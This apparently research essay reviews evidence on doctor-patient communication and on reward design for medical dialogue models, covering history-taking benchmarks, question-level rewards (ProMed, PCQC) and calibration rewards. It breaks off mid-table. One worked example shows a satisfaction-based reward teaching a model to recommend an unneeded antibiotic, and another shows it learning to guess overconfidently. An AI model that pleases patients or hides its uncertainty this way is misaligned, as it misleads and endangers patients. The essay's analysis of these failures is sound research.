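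Some studies avoid the problem. One in the same review used pharmacy records to check whether 2,571 patients with high blood pressure had refilled their prescriptions, so a patient's good mood could not have inflated the measure of adherence. Better communication was associated with 1.38 times the odds of adherence. But patients who get on well with their doctors may still differ from others in ways that affect whether they refill their prescriptions.

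*The Impact of Patient-Centered Care on Outcomes* measured patient-centred communication in 315 patients' visits to 39 family physicians, both by scoring recordings of the visits and by asking the patients how patient-centred their visit had been. Patients who rated their visit as more patient-centred had better health afterwards, and their doctors ordered fewer tests and referrals. The scores from the recordings were not directly related to patients' health or to the number of tests and referrals.

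This could mean that the patients' answers reflected their mood, or that the patient's experience of a visit is what matters and the scorers missed part of it. Either explanation is a problem for a developer who relies on a model judge, because the judge works from the transcript, much as the scorers worked from the recordings.

Research on shared decision-making in cancer care shows a similar pattern. Elston Lafata, Shay and Winship (2017), in *Understanding the influences and impact of patient‐clinician communication in cancer care*, counted how often shared decision-making was associated with better outcomes. This was the case in 12 of 37 results when patients judged whether they had shared the decision, and in 2 of 11 when observers judged. Most of these positive results concerned feelings and knowledge, such as satisfaction or understanding. Only 1 of the 11 results on health was positive,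 and no study had compared observers' ratings with health.

According to *Shared decision making*, a review of research on asthma, patients who gave their practitioner the highest empathy scores in a 2009 study had milder and shorter colds. Empathy may help people recover from a cold, but people with mild colds may also give higher scores.

### What happens when researchers change the conversation

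A randomized trial deals with these problems by choosing at random who gets the training or coaching. On average, the trained doctors' patients will then be as healthy, young and well educated as other doctors' patients.

*Assessing the effects of physician-patient interactions on the outcomes of chronic disease* (Kaplan, Greenfield and Ware, 1989) presented data from four clinical trials in patients with chronic illnesses. Better health, measured by blood pressure, blood sugar, daily functioning or the patient's own assessment, was consistently related to specific aspects of the conversation between doctor and patient. This relation between how a visit went and how the patient did later is a correlation, even though the data came from trials. To show cause, researchers have to compare the randomly assigned groups.

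Griffin and colleagues reviewed 35 trials, published up to 1999 and involving more than 13,500 patients, that tried to improve the conversation between patients and practitioners. Some trials prepared patients for the visit, some trained practitioners and some did both. The conversation improved significantly in 22 of the 30 trials that measured it. Health improved less often. Of the 25 trials with health as the main outcome, 11 found a significant benefit. Only two of the six that measured disease objectively found one.

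Much of this evidence is weak. Half the trials followed patients for four weeks or less. Only four of the trials that measured health outcomes met the reviewers' quality standards, though three of those four found that patients felt significantly better. Only one of the 35 trials included an analysis of whether the change in the conversation explained the change in the outcome.

One of the simplest methods was to give the practitioner, before the visit, a note or questionnaire in which the patient described her concerns or how well she was managing day to day. Three trials tested this, and all found significant improvements in anxiety or daily functioning. The bus driver could have written "my mother has multiple sclerosis" on such a note.

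#### Two diabetes trials

Two of the trials that Griffin and colleagues describe involved patients with diabetes but had very different results. In one, an American trial, researchers coached patients to ask questions and negotiate, and went through information from their medical records with them before they saw the doctor. Twelve weeks later, their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, differed from that of the comparison group by 2 percentage points, which Griffin and colleagues consider clinically important.

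In the other trial, led by Kinmonth and published in 1998, researchers trained British doctors and nurses to listen to newly diagnosed patients and find out what they wanted to discuss. The patients also received a leaflet encouraging them to ask questions. The researchers randomized whole practices, with 250 patients in total. The patients of the trained staff reported greater well-being, but their body mass index was 2 points higher than in the comparison group, a difference of nearly 6 kilograms for someone 1.70 metres tall. Their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, were also higher. A somewhat similar trial found that the intervention had no significant effect on blood sugar and that the group receiving it had worse daily functioning.

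Perhaps the trained staff spent so much of the visit on the patients' concerns that they neglected diet and weight. Rewarding only the diagnosis can make a model neglect the patient's concerns, but Kinmonth's trial suggests that rewarding only attention to those concerns instead might make it neglect the disease.

#### The size of the average effect

In *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014) used stricter criteria. They included only randomized trials in adults that changed the clinician's behaviour and measured health, either objectively or with a validated scale such as a pain score. They didn't count satisfaction or adherence as health outcomes, and they excluded trials in which one group had longer visits. Thirteen trials qualified, out of 6,459 articles from the database search and others from earlier reviews.

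For each trial they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean with intervention − mean without) / standard deviation

A positive d means better health. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Effects in the trials ranged from −0.23 to 0.66 and averaged 0.11, with a p-value of 0.02. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that the average patient in the intervention group did better than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

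Kelley and colleagues defend this effect size as respectable by the standards of medicine, citing a d of 0.06 for aspirin in preventing heart attacks over five years and 0.08 for the effect of smoking on men's mortality over eight. But the comparison is too favorable. Most people don't have a heart attack in any five-year period, with or without aspirin, so d will be tiny even for a drug that prevents a large share of heart attacks. Pain and blood pressure, however, vary in every patient, and a d of 0.11 on a pain scale is a slight change that many patients wouldn't notice.

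It is also unclear how much of the 0.11 comes from the relationship. In eight of the trials, the intervention also included something else, such as written materials, coaching or monthly performance reports for the doctors. Only five tested the relationship alone. In one trial, the comparison clinicians were told to be less empathic and talk as little as possible, and in another they had to act in a controlling way. Those two trials may have measured the harm of bad communication as much as the benefit of good communication.

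On the other hand, the true potential could be larger. Most of the trials weren't designed to test the relationship, and some may have made clinicians use the same technique with every patient. Visits were also equally long in both groups, so the estimate covers only what better talk can achieve in the same amount of time. A dialogue model could talk for longer because it doesn't keep other patients waiting, but these trials don't show whether patients would benefit from that.

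#### Empathy

Trials of empathy training point to a similar effect. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* re-examines seven randomized trials from an earlier review by Howick and colleagues. Three concerned chronic pain, and the others covered anxiety, distress in cancer patients, irritable bowel syndrome and satisfaction after a primary care visit. On average, outcomes were 0.18 standard deviations better (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32) when practitioners had trained to be more empathic.

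These are nearly all measures of how patients feel. The trials reasonably support the claim that empathy slightly reduces pain and distress, but the claim that it reduces mortality comes from observational studies. Some of the evidence on diabetes is also observational. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Hojat and colleagues, on doctors' empathy and the health of their diabetic patients, as an example of observational research that can't establish cause.

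The effect of warmth is also hard to separate from the effect of information. *Healing in a Social Context* describes a 2001 review in which Di Blasi and colleagues examined 25 trials and rated most of them as poor. None of the trials changed only the emotional side of care. In four, practitioners gave information in a warm and accepting way, and their patients did better than patients who got neutral treatment. A model that only adds phrases like "I'm so sorry to hear that" to its questions leaves out the information those practitioners gave.

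### Adherence

If doctors' communication improves health by helping patients follow their treatment, its effect should be easier to see in adherence than in health. *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (Zolnierek and DiMatteo, 2009) pooled 106 correlational studies and 21 experiments that trained doctors in communication. In the correlational studies, patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following their treatment. In the experiments, training multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.62.

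About half of patients with chronic conditions don't take long-term treatment as prescribed. If the odds of taking it as prescribed were 1.62 times as high, about 62% of patients would do so, or 12 more in every hundred. That would be a substantial gain from a few days of training.

Newer trials are less encouraging. Keshtkar and colleagues searched for studies from 2014 to January 2025 and found six randomized trials, with 733 patients. The average effect on adherence was 0.42 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.93, so the true effect could be anywhere from none to large. They call the effect small, though by the usual convention it is close to medium. A bigger problem is that the trials disagree. The table gives the difference between the groups in each trial, calculated from the averages in the review. A minus sign means the comparison group adhered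 better.

| Who talked with the patients | Patients | Difference in adherence, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, cancer | 80 | 1.8 |
| Pharmacists, diabetes | 377 | 0.2 |
| Pharmacists, by telephone | 186 | −0.1 |
| Hospital doctors, cancer | 44 | −0.2 |
| Pharmacists, pneumonia | 30 | not available (87% against 64%) |
| Pharmacists, heart failure | 16 | 0.3 |

Much of the average comes from one trial of 80 patients, who reported their own adherence. The four pharmacist trials together give 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. In the only trial with doctors, the comparison group did slightly better. Keshtkar and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled result as very low, yet they conclude that communication training is a worthwhile investment. The trials they pooled don't rule that out, but most of the support for it comes from the surveys.

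Communication interventions at hospital discharge had better results. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* pooled 15 trials with 4,033 patients and found that those who received an intervention were 24% more likely to be following their treatment 30 days later. The benefit was clear in trials where patients' average age was over 65, but not in trials of younger patients. However, nine of the 15 trials had a high risk of bias, and a statistical test suggested that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

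Patients leaving hospital have a lot of new instructions to remember, so explanation plausibly matters more then, though the evidence isn't strong enough to settle this. If it does, an average over all kinds of consultation would understate the effect of communication in the cases where it matters most.

Even a real gain in adherence could be almost invisible in a trial that measured health. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke over five years from 10% to 7% in people who take it. If better communication raises the number who take it from 500 in a thousand to 620, it prevents

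120 × 0.03 = 3.6

strokes per thousand patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 92,000 patients in each group. The largest trial in Kelley and colleagues' review had 7,557 altogether. Across millions of users, 3.6 strokes per thousand would be a great many strokes, so a developer shouldn't take the lack of a measurable effect on health in ordinary trials as proof that a clear explanation is worthless.

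### Satisfied patients and worse treatment

Health is hard to measure and patient satisfaction is quick to collect, which makes satisfaction a tempting substitute. Several studies in *The impact of doctor–patient communication on medication adherence and blood pressure control* use satisfaction with the doctor's communication as the expected predictor of adherence. Satisfaction would also be easy to add as a reward for a medical dialogue model, using a star rating at the end of each chat.

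But satisfaction and health can move in opposite directions. Epstein and Street cite a study in which diabetic patients who were more satisfied with their care controlled their weight less well. In Kinmonth's study, patients felt better but weighed more. Epstein and Street also note that patients who ask questions and assert themselves can cause friction with their doctor and end up less satisfied, even if they understand their illness better.

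Patients sometimes want a treatment that won't help them. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, reviewed studies based on recordings of medical visits. They think patients' involvement is generally good for treatment but has a "dark side". Patients rarely asked outright for medicine, with one request across 138 visits for moderate to severe pain and one across 68 adult visits for coughs, colds and similar infections. Other open lobbying, such as saying that a drug had worked before, occurred in 13% of the 68 adult visits and in 9% of 360 visits for children. In one small study of psychiatric visits, the figure was 42%.

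Most pressure on doctors to prescribe antibiotics is indirect. When a patient says "I'm worried it's strep throat", she is suggesting a bacterial infection, and doctors are more likely to think she expects an antibiotic, and to prescribe one, than if she had just said her throat was sore. Some patients mention a holiday or an important day at work. When one doctor asked whether a boy was coughing a lot, the parent replied, "Not a lot but it sounds deep". Researchers have found that such hints are associated with inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for these infections.

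Much of this evidence is also correlational, and a worried parent may be right that a child is sicker than he looks. But in a randomized trial, patient actors presented symptoms of mental illness to doctors and asked for a specific brand of medicine, asked for medicine in general, or made no request. Those who asked were significantly more likely to get a prescription or a referral, so a request can change what a doctor does even when the symptoms are the same. Whether that is good depends on whether the patient needed the treatment, which her satisfaction doesn't measure.

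Adding a satisfaction score to a reward for the correct diagnosis could make this worse. Suppose a simulated patient has a cold, hopes for an antibiotic and rates the conversation at the end, with each star worth 1 point. The model makes eight attempts and earns 1 point in each for correctly diagnosing a viral infection. In four attempts, it recommends the antibiotic anyway and gets five stars, for a total reward of 6. In the other four, it explains why an antibiotic won't help and gets four stars, for a total of 5. Because the diagnosis reward is the same in all eight, only the ratings affect the advantages. GRPO therefore gives an advantage of +1 to each attempt that recommended the useless drug and −1 to each that gave the honest explanation.

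## Asking questions and taking the history

The model in that example already had the diagnosis, a cold. To reach a diagnosis, a doctor or a model has to take a history, which means asking about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and daily life. The argument for rewarding a correct diagnosis rests partly on how often the diagnosis depends on these questions.

### What the history contributes

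Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975), in *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, measured how often the history is enough to make a diagnosis. Physicians in a general outpatient clinic noted the referring doctor's diagnosis for each new patient, then wrote down their own after taking the history and again after the physical examination. Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the clinic's diagnosis by then. The referral letter and the history had been enough for 66 of the 80 patients. The examination helped in seven patients and laboratory tests in another seven.

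The questions asked in the clinic don't fully account for those 66. In 37 patients the clinic ended up agreeing with the referring doctor, who had presumably asked some questions already. The clinic also made the final diagnosis, so a physician's first impression could have influenced it. But when the history failed, examination and tests usually didn't provide a diagnosis either. In eight patients, the history left physicians with almost no idea what was wrong. The examination gave a diagnosis in two of them and tests in one, while the other five still had no definite physical cause two months later.

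In *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients, but the share depends on the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 people with chest symptoms in which doctors had the right diagnosis after the history for only 41% of them. Hampton and colleagues warn against applying their own figure to anyone other than non-urgent patients referred by another doctor. All six patients whose diagnosis changed after the examination had heart or circulation problems, such as a murmur, which a text-only model can't hear.

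A question can be valuable even if the answer doesn't settle the diagnosis. The article on students also cites a study of 341 people who had fainted. Of those who had fainted because of their heart, 95% had a history of heart disease, but so did more than half of the others. If the heart is the cause in 20 of every 100 people who faint, 19 of those 20 would report a history of heart disease, and so would 44 of the other 80. A yes would therefore raise the probability of a cardiac cause from 20% to 30% (19 of 63), and a no would lower it to about 3% (1 of 37).

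A doctor would want to ask a question that shows whether a patient's risk of a heart problem is 30% or 3%, because a 30% risk calls for tests and a 3% risk may not. But if a model gets 1 point for naming the right cause and nothing for a wrong one, its best guess is "not the heart" after either answer. Unless the model combines the answer with others, the question can't change its guess, so the reward doesn't encourage asking it.

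Mistakes in the encounter between doctor and patient also contribute to many missed diagnoses. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of general practitioners reviewed the notes of 2,057 consultations in 21 English practices. They agreed that the doctor had at least possibly missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 of them, or 4.3%. Of those 89, 61 involved a mistake in the encounter, such as in taking the history, examining the patient or choosing tests. The reviewers thought 37% of the missed chances had caused moderate to severe avoidable harm.

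That category is too broad to show how many of the 61 were due to poor questioning. The reviewers also saw only what the doctor had written down. Notes don't usually show which questions the doctor failed to ask, so the reviewers probably missed some of these mistakes.

### The patient's own agenda

Patients bring three concerns to a primary care visit on average, according to Stivers and Tate, but an opening such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one. A doctor who pursues that one efficiently may reach the right diagnosis and never hear about the others.

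A single word in a question may affect how a patient answers. In one trial, researchers compared "Is there something else you'd like to discuss?" with the same question using "anything". The word "anything" favours a no, while "something" favours a yes. Stivers and Tate describe the trial when discussing how the way doctors ask questions can help uncover important problems that weren't the reason for the visit. A model could easily make the same change.

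Some doctors learn to start a consultation by agreeing with the patient on a list of topics, which researchers call agenda-setting. The review protocol *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* links it to higher satisfaction, better adherence and fewer unaddressed or last-minute concerns. Most of these findings are associations, and researchers have defined and measured agenda-setting inconsistently.

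Taking a good history includes letting patients finish. Doctors who took the training in *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?* mentioned keeping quiet after a question and talking less at the beginning. One learned something very important about a patient's problem, "but only after the third 'uh-huh'". Some thought the techniques made it harder to finish visits on time, while another felt less rushed. In a text chat, answering the patient's first message with a narrow question before finding out whether she has finished is equivalent to interrupting her.

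### From reading a case to asking about it

Medical exam questions give a model a history that someone else has already taken. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, by Johri, Jeong and colleagues, describes CRAFT-MD, a framework in which the model has to take the history itself by questioning a simulated patient. The patient's answers come from 2,000 written cases. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with and without a choice of four answers.

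| What GPT-4 had to work with | Four answers to choose from | No answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its conversation with the patient, rewritten as a summary | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

When GPT-4 chose from four possible answers, its accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower if it had to ask for the facts than if it was given them. Rewriting the conversation as one paragraph raised accuracy by 4 points, so GPT-4 had some trouble using facts scattered over many turns. Most of the remaining 15-point drop was presumably due to facts it never obtained. Dermatologists who read 45 of its conversations about skin diseases judged that it had taken a complete history in 32.

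Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, found that letting a model ask questions could make it less accurate. They gave models only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Models that could ask questions before answering asked none in most cases, and were 11.3% less accurate, in relative terms, than models that had to answer at once. On one set of cases, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 55.8% with the full record, 45.6% when it had to answer at once and 42.2% when it could ask questions.

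When GPT-3.5 did ask questions, it often repeated itself or asked for something the record didn't contain. After the researchers deleted the repeated questions and turned the rest into a paragraph, the model's accuracy rose to 2.3 points higher than when it answered immediately. The questions had brought in useful facts, but the model had used them badly. Accuracy also improved when the model had to rate its confidence and give reasons before deciding whether to ask.

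Much stronger models have replaced those tested in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The studies still show that a model can fail by not asking questions, by asking poor ones or by misusing the answers, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these failures.

### Scoring the questions separately

One way to separate them is to have the same model make every diagnosis. *ALFA* (2025) does this with MediQ's cases. It changes only the part of the system that writes the questions, while a small Llama model decides when to stop asking and makes the diagnosis. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same on a larger scale. In its benchmark, MAQuE, eleven models question simulated patients and GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from each conversation.

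MAQuE has about 3,000 simulated patients across 21 medical specialties. The researchers split each patient's record into small facts, and the patient reveals at most three per question. Some patients speak vaguely, forget when a symptom began, or become frustrated or worried. The model being tested asks one question per turn and has to stop after ten turns. GPT-4o mini plays the patients and grades the conversations.

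One patient is a 65-year-old farmer whose lower lip has been dry and painful for four weeks. His record lists eleven facts, including several past skin cancers, no habit of licking his lips and no creams apart from Vaseline. The correct diagnosis is actinic cheilitis, a form of sun damage. A doctor who learned about his job and the skin cancers could probably guess this without most of the other facts.

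In the next table, information coverage is the share of a case's facts that the model obtained. All scores except the number of questions run from 0 to 1.

| Model asking the questions | Diagnostic accuracy | Information coverage | Empathy | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None: main complaint only* | 0.404 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.374 | 0.522 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.684 | 0.302 | 0.458 | 8.7 |
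| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.672 | 0.288 | 0.669 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.662 | 0.385 | 0.774 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.322 | 0.409 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.614 | 0.312 | 0.733 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.584 | 0.263 | 0.644 | 7.6 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 0.578 | 0.338 | 0.434 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.555 | 0.226 | 0.544 | 5.1 |
| UltraMedical | 0.540 | 0.225 | 0.877 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 0.464 | 0.187 | 0.644 | 8.1 |
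| *None: full record* | 0.852 | – | – | – |

GPT-4o's questions led to the most correct diagnoses. They uncovered only 37% of the facts, but closed 64% of the gap in diagnostic accuracy between knowing only the main complaint and knowing the full record.

Even so, models that learned more about the patient usually diagnosed more accurately. Across the eleven models, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.8 with coverage and about −0.3 with empathy. The second correlation is too weak to mean much with so few models. Gong and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between accuracy and empathy, but Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-highest empathy score and was only 3 points behind the leader in accuracy. The scores fit a simpler explanation, that being good at diagnosis doesn't make a model empathetic. UltraMedical, a medical model, had the highest empathy score and the second-lowest accuracy.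 Gong and colleagues think the reward used in its training probably explains its empathy.

All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Coverage scores are also limited by the number of facts a conversation can reveal. The licensing-exam cases, the largest group, average 36 facts each, but ten answers of at most three facts can reveal only 30, too few to cover the average case. Many of the facts are examination findings or test results, which a real patient may not know. Gong and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's grades with those of seven people without medical training. The grades had a correlation of 0.99 for empathy and 0.66 for clarity, but the comparison didn't include coverage.

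The researchers also varied the patients and the instructions, this time using GPT-4o mini to ask the questions and make the diagnosis. When the patients were less forthcoming, vaguer and more emotional, the model's coverage fell from 0.513 to 0.395 and its accuracy from 0.576 to 0.514. Its empathy score rose from 0.415 to 0.717, perhaps because the patients expressed more emotion for it to respond to.

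Telling the model to cover the standard headings of a history, such as symptoms, past illnesses and examination results, made it worse on almost every measure. It asked more questions, but accuracy fell to 0.486, coverage to 0.350 and empathy to 0.408. The list of headings evidently didn't help this model choose its next question.

### Rewarding a single question

Training might teach that choice better than instructions do, but a reward for the final diagnosis doesn't show which question helped. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each question credit for the new facts it brings in, depending on each fact's weight. After each answer, the model writes an updated summary of the patient's case, and a second model checks which facts from the record appear in it.

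To set the weights, they use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are facts, and the winnings of a set of facts S are

v(S) = log P(correct answer | S)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer when it knows only those facts. A fact's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to v, over all the orders in which the facts could arrive.

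Suppose a model gives the farmer's true diagnosis a probability of 0.25 if it knows neither his job nor his past skin cancers, 0.75 if it knows one of them and 0.80 if it knows both. Removing either fact while keeping the other lowers v by only log(0.80/0.75), or about 0.06, so this test would make both facts look nearly worthless. In the Shapley calculation, the fact added first raises v by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, and the second raises it by 0.06. Each fact comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets the average of the two, about 0.58.

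ProMed then converts the Shapley values φ into weights:

wᵢ = exp(φᵢ) / (exp(φ₁) + … + exp(φₙ))

This step narrows the differences between facts. If the farmer's other nine facts had values of 0, each would still get a weight of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for his job or his skin cancers. ProMed therefore also gives some reward for facts with no bearing on the diagnosis, so a question about a patient's fears or home life would earn something if the record contained the answer.

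Ding and colleagues compared ProMed with GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. With Llama 3.1 8B on cases from MedQA, a collection of exam questions, ProMed scored 55.6% and GRPO 54.6%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty reported for either score. On CMB, a Chinese collection, ProMed was clearly ahead, with 59.3% to GRPO's 51.4%. Clinicians also rated ProMed's questions higher than those of the untrained model.

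#### Comparing questions that nobody asked

PCQC, by Li and colleagues (a different group from MediQ's), rewards a question for being better than the alternatives. At some point in a training conversation, the policy proposes four questions. The simulated patient answers all four from the record, but the conversation continues with only the first. For each question, a second model is given the conversation plus that question and its answer, and the probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis is the question's score. PCQC converts these scores into credits using GRPO's formula, applied to the four questions instead of to whole consultations, and uses the credits alongside the usual reward for the final diagnosis.

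To check whether the scores identify good questions, the researchers took 128 cases, generated four opening questions for each case and continued the conversation eight times from the answer to each one. Conversations that began with the highest-scoring question reached the correct diagnosis 65.1% of the time, against 60.9% for the average question. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.4 to 7.0 points, so the scores do help predict which questions lead to a correct diagnosis.

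The evidence that PCQC beats training on the final answer alone is less clear. Its accuracy averaged 63.1% over four test sets and three training runs, compared with 58.7% for ordinary GRPO, and it asked 1.5 questions per patient rather than 2.3. The next table compares one trained model of each kind, case by case.

| Test set | Cases | PCQC's lead in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
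|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,268 | 5.5 | 2.3 to 8.7 |
| MedMCQA | 536 | 4.5 | −0.6 to 9.5 |
| MedicalExam | 150 | 1.3 | −6.7 to 9.3 |
| iCRAFT-MD | 139 | 1.4 | −5.8 to 8.6 |

PCQC's lead is clear only on MedQA, which the researchers also used to develop the method and to choose which version of each model to test. On the other three sets combined, PCQC got 28 more cases right out of 825, a lead of 3.4 percentage points with a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 7.2. PCQC is probably better, but these tests don't establish it.

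PCQC seems to learn more from each consultation. When both methods made four attempts per case, training on the final answer alone averaged 49.4% on three of the test sets, and PCQC averaged 59.6%. Ordinary GRPO closed more than half of that gap when it made 32 attempts per case, which took about as much total computation as PCQC.

An average of 1.5 questions is very few for a medical history. The policy can ask so few partly because it is given a list of possible answers at the start and only has to choose from it. Real consultations don't provide such a list, and CRAFT-MD's table shows how much GPT-4 depended on one.

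### Questions that don't change the diagnosis

PCQC can discourage a question about a patient's fears, not just fail to reward it. Suppose the policy is talking to the bus driver and proposes these four questions. The scores are invented.

| Question | Probability of carpal tunnel syndrome after the answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Does shaking your hand help? | 0.70 | +1.20 |
| Which fingers tingle? | 0.62 | +0.24 |
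| Do you have diabetes? | 0.58 | −0.24 |
| What worries you most about this? | 0.50 | −1.20 |

PCQC's simulated patient is instructed to reply "The patient cannot answer this question" when no fact in the record fits. Her record doesn't mention her fears, so asking about them doesn't help the diagnosis. The other three questions do help, so this one scores below the average and training makes it less likely. An outcome reward would have neither encouraged nor discouraged it.

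Adding her mother's multiple sclerosis to the record might not help, because it would be evidence for multiple sclerosis and could lower the scoring model's probability of carpal tunnel syndrome below 0.50. A question about family history can still be worth asking, because in other patients the answer points to the right disease. But asking about a worry that has no connection with the disease can never improve the score.

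The same is true of many questions about a patient's circumstances and preferences. Asking the bus driver whether she can sleep in a splint, or would rather have an injection than wear one for six weeks, doesn't help diagnose her hand, but her answers may decide whether the treatment works. Some questions serve both purposes, such as asking about the farmer's job, which is a clue to his diagnosis and also affects how he can protect his lip from the sun. A diagnosis reward would encourage a model to ask about his job, but not to ask whether he is afraid the cancer has come back, as a man with his history might well be. His record in MAQuE doesn't mention any fears. ResidencyRL, whose reward also covers the conversation, improved at taking a social history.

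Simulated patients also influence how a model learns to ask questions. In MAQuE, Gong and colleagues instruct the patient to answer a general question about symptoms with only the main complaint, leaving out details such as how long it has lasted. The open question that doctors learn to ask at the start of a visit therefore gets almost no information, and a series of narrow questions gets more. Real users also leave out symptoms, but no rule stops them from volunteering them. A model trained with such simulated patients could learn to avoid open questions, even though these work with real people.

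### When there are too many questions

Asking too many questions can make even the diagnosis less accurate. In MediQ, accuracy rose as the researchers made the model more cautious about answering. But when they fixed the number of questions in advance, instead of letting the model stop once it was confident, setting the number too high lowered accuracy. Gong and colleagues also point out that long questioning tires patients and can put them in a bad mood.

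Most of the models in MAQuE didn't seem to know when to stop. Six of the eleven asked more than 9.5 questions on average out of a maximum of ten, so they must usually have continued until the limit stopped them. UltraMedical used almost every turn and still found less than a quarter of the facts. DeepSeek-V3 obtained more of the record per question than any other model, but it stopped after about five questions, when GPT-5 often still had too little to go on. (Part of its advantage may be that first questions tend to be the most productive.)

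Training can make a model ask too few questions or too many. The outcome reward in Murphy and Saenz's experiments left their policy asking too few. ProMed made a model ask too many in a test outside medicine, where it had to decide whether a question was clear enough to answer or needed clarifying. Ding and colleagues found that the untrained model correctly chose to answer 48% of the clear questions at once, while the trained model did so for only 34%. They describe this caution as desirable in high-stakes fields, but a patient who has already explained herself clearly might find the extra questions annoying.

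Subtracting points for every question is a crude remedy because a model loses as many points for asking what the patient is afraid of as for asking about the same cough a second time. In MediQ, Li and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2 points just by deleting repeated questions from its conversations. Penalizing only repeated questions would discourage repetition without discouraging questions about the patient's fears.

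## Stating uncertainty and planning for error

Even good questions often leave some doubt about the diagnosis. A doctor may think the bus driver has carpal tunnel syndrome but not yet be able to rule out a pinched nerve in her neck. The doctor can tell her this and explain what would show that the first diagnosis was wrong. A reward for the correct diagnosis doesn't train a model to do either.

### Why a guess beats "I can't tell yet"

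If a correct diagnosis scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "it's carpal tunnel syndrome" and "it's probably carpal tunnel syndrome, but I'm only 60% sure" score the same. "I can't tell yet" scores 0, like a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, which is better than not guessing.

GRPO trains this preference into the policy. Suppose that of eight attempts at a hard case, two end in a correct guess, four in a wrong guess and two in a statement of uncertainty. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct guess has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six attempts has −0.58. The advantages of the six guesses add up to about +1.15, and those of the two statements of uncertainty to about −1.15. Training therefore makes guessing more likely, even though two thirds of the guesses were wrong.

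Subtracting points for wrong answers helps. If a wrong diagnosis costs k points and declining to answer earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer if its confidence is above 50%, and with k = 3, if it is above 75%. But whether its confidence was 76% or 99%, it would only name the disease, and the patient couldn't tell which.

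### Rewarding honest confidence

To fix this, a developer can have the model state its confidence and score that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts.

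Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it says 60%, it loses 0.4² = 0.16 when it is right and 0.6² = 0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it says 100%, it loses nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. In general, a model that is right with probability p loses

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

on average. It can't do anything about the first part without a better answer, but it can reduce the second part to zero by stating its true chance of being right. Agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right is called calibration.

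The squared penalty wouldn't work alone, because a model could name a disease that the patient obviously doesn't have, give it 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. With c added, a model that states its true probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right then gets 0.36, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09 and a deliberate mistake gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best by giving the most probable diagnosis and its true probability.

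A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but because it has no upper limit, it can make a deliberately wrong diagnosis score higher than the model's best guess. A model that is 60% sure of its diagnosis would gain an average of 0.60 for correctness and lose an average of 0.67 to the penalty, for a net score of −0.07. It could score zero by naming an impossible disease with 0% confidence.

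#### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on general knowledge questions with accompanying paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had too little information, as doctors do. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

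Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. A value of 0 would be perfect.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
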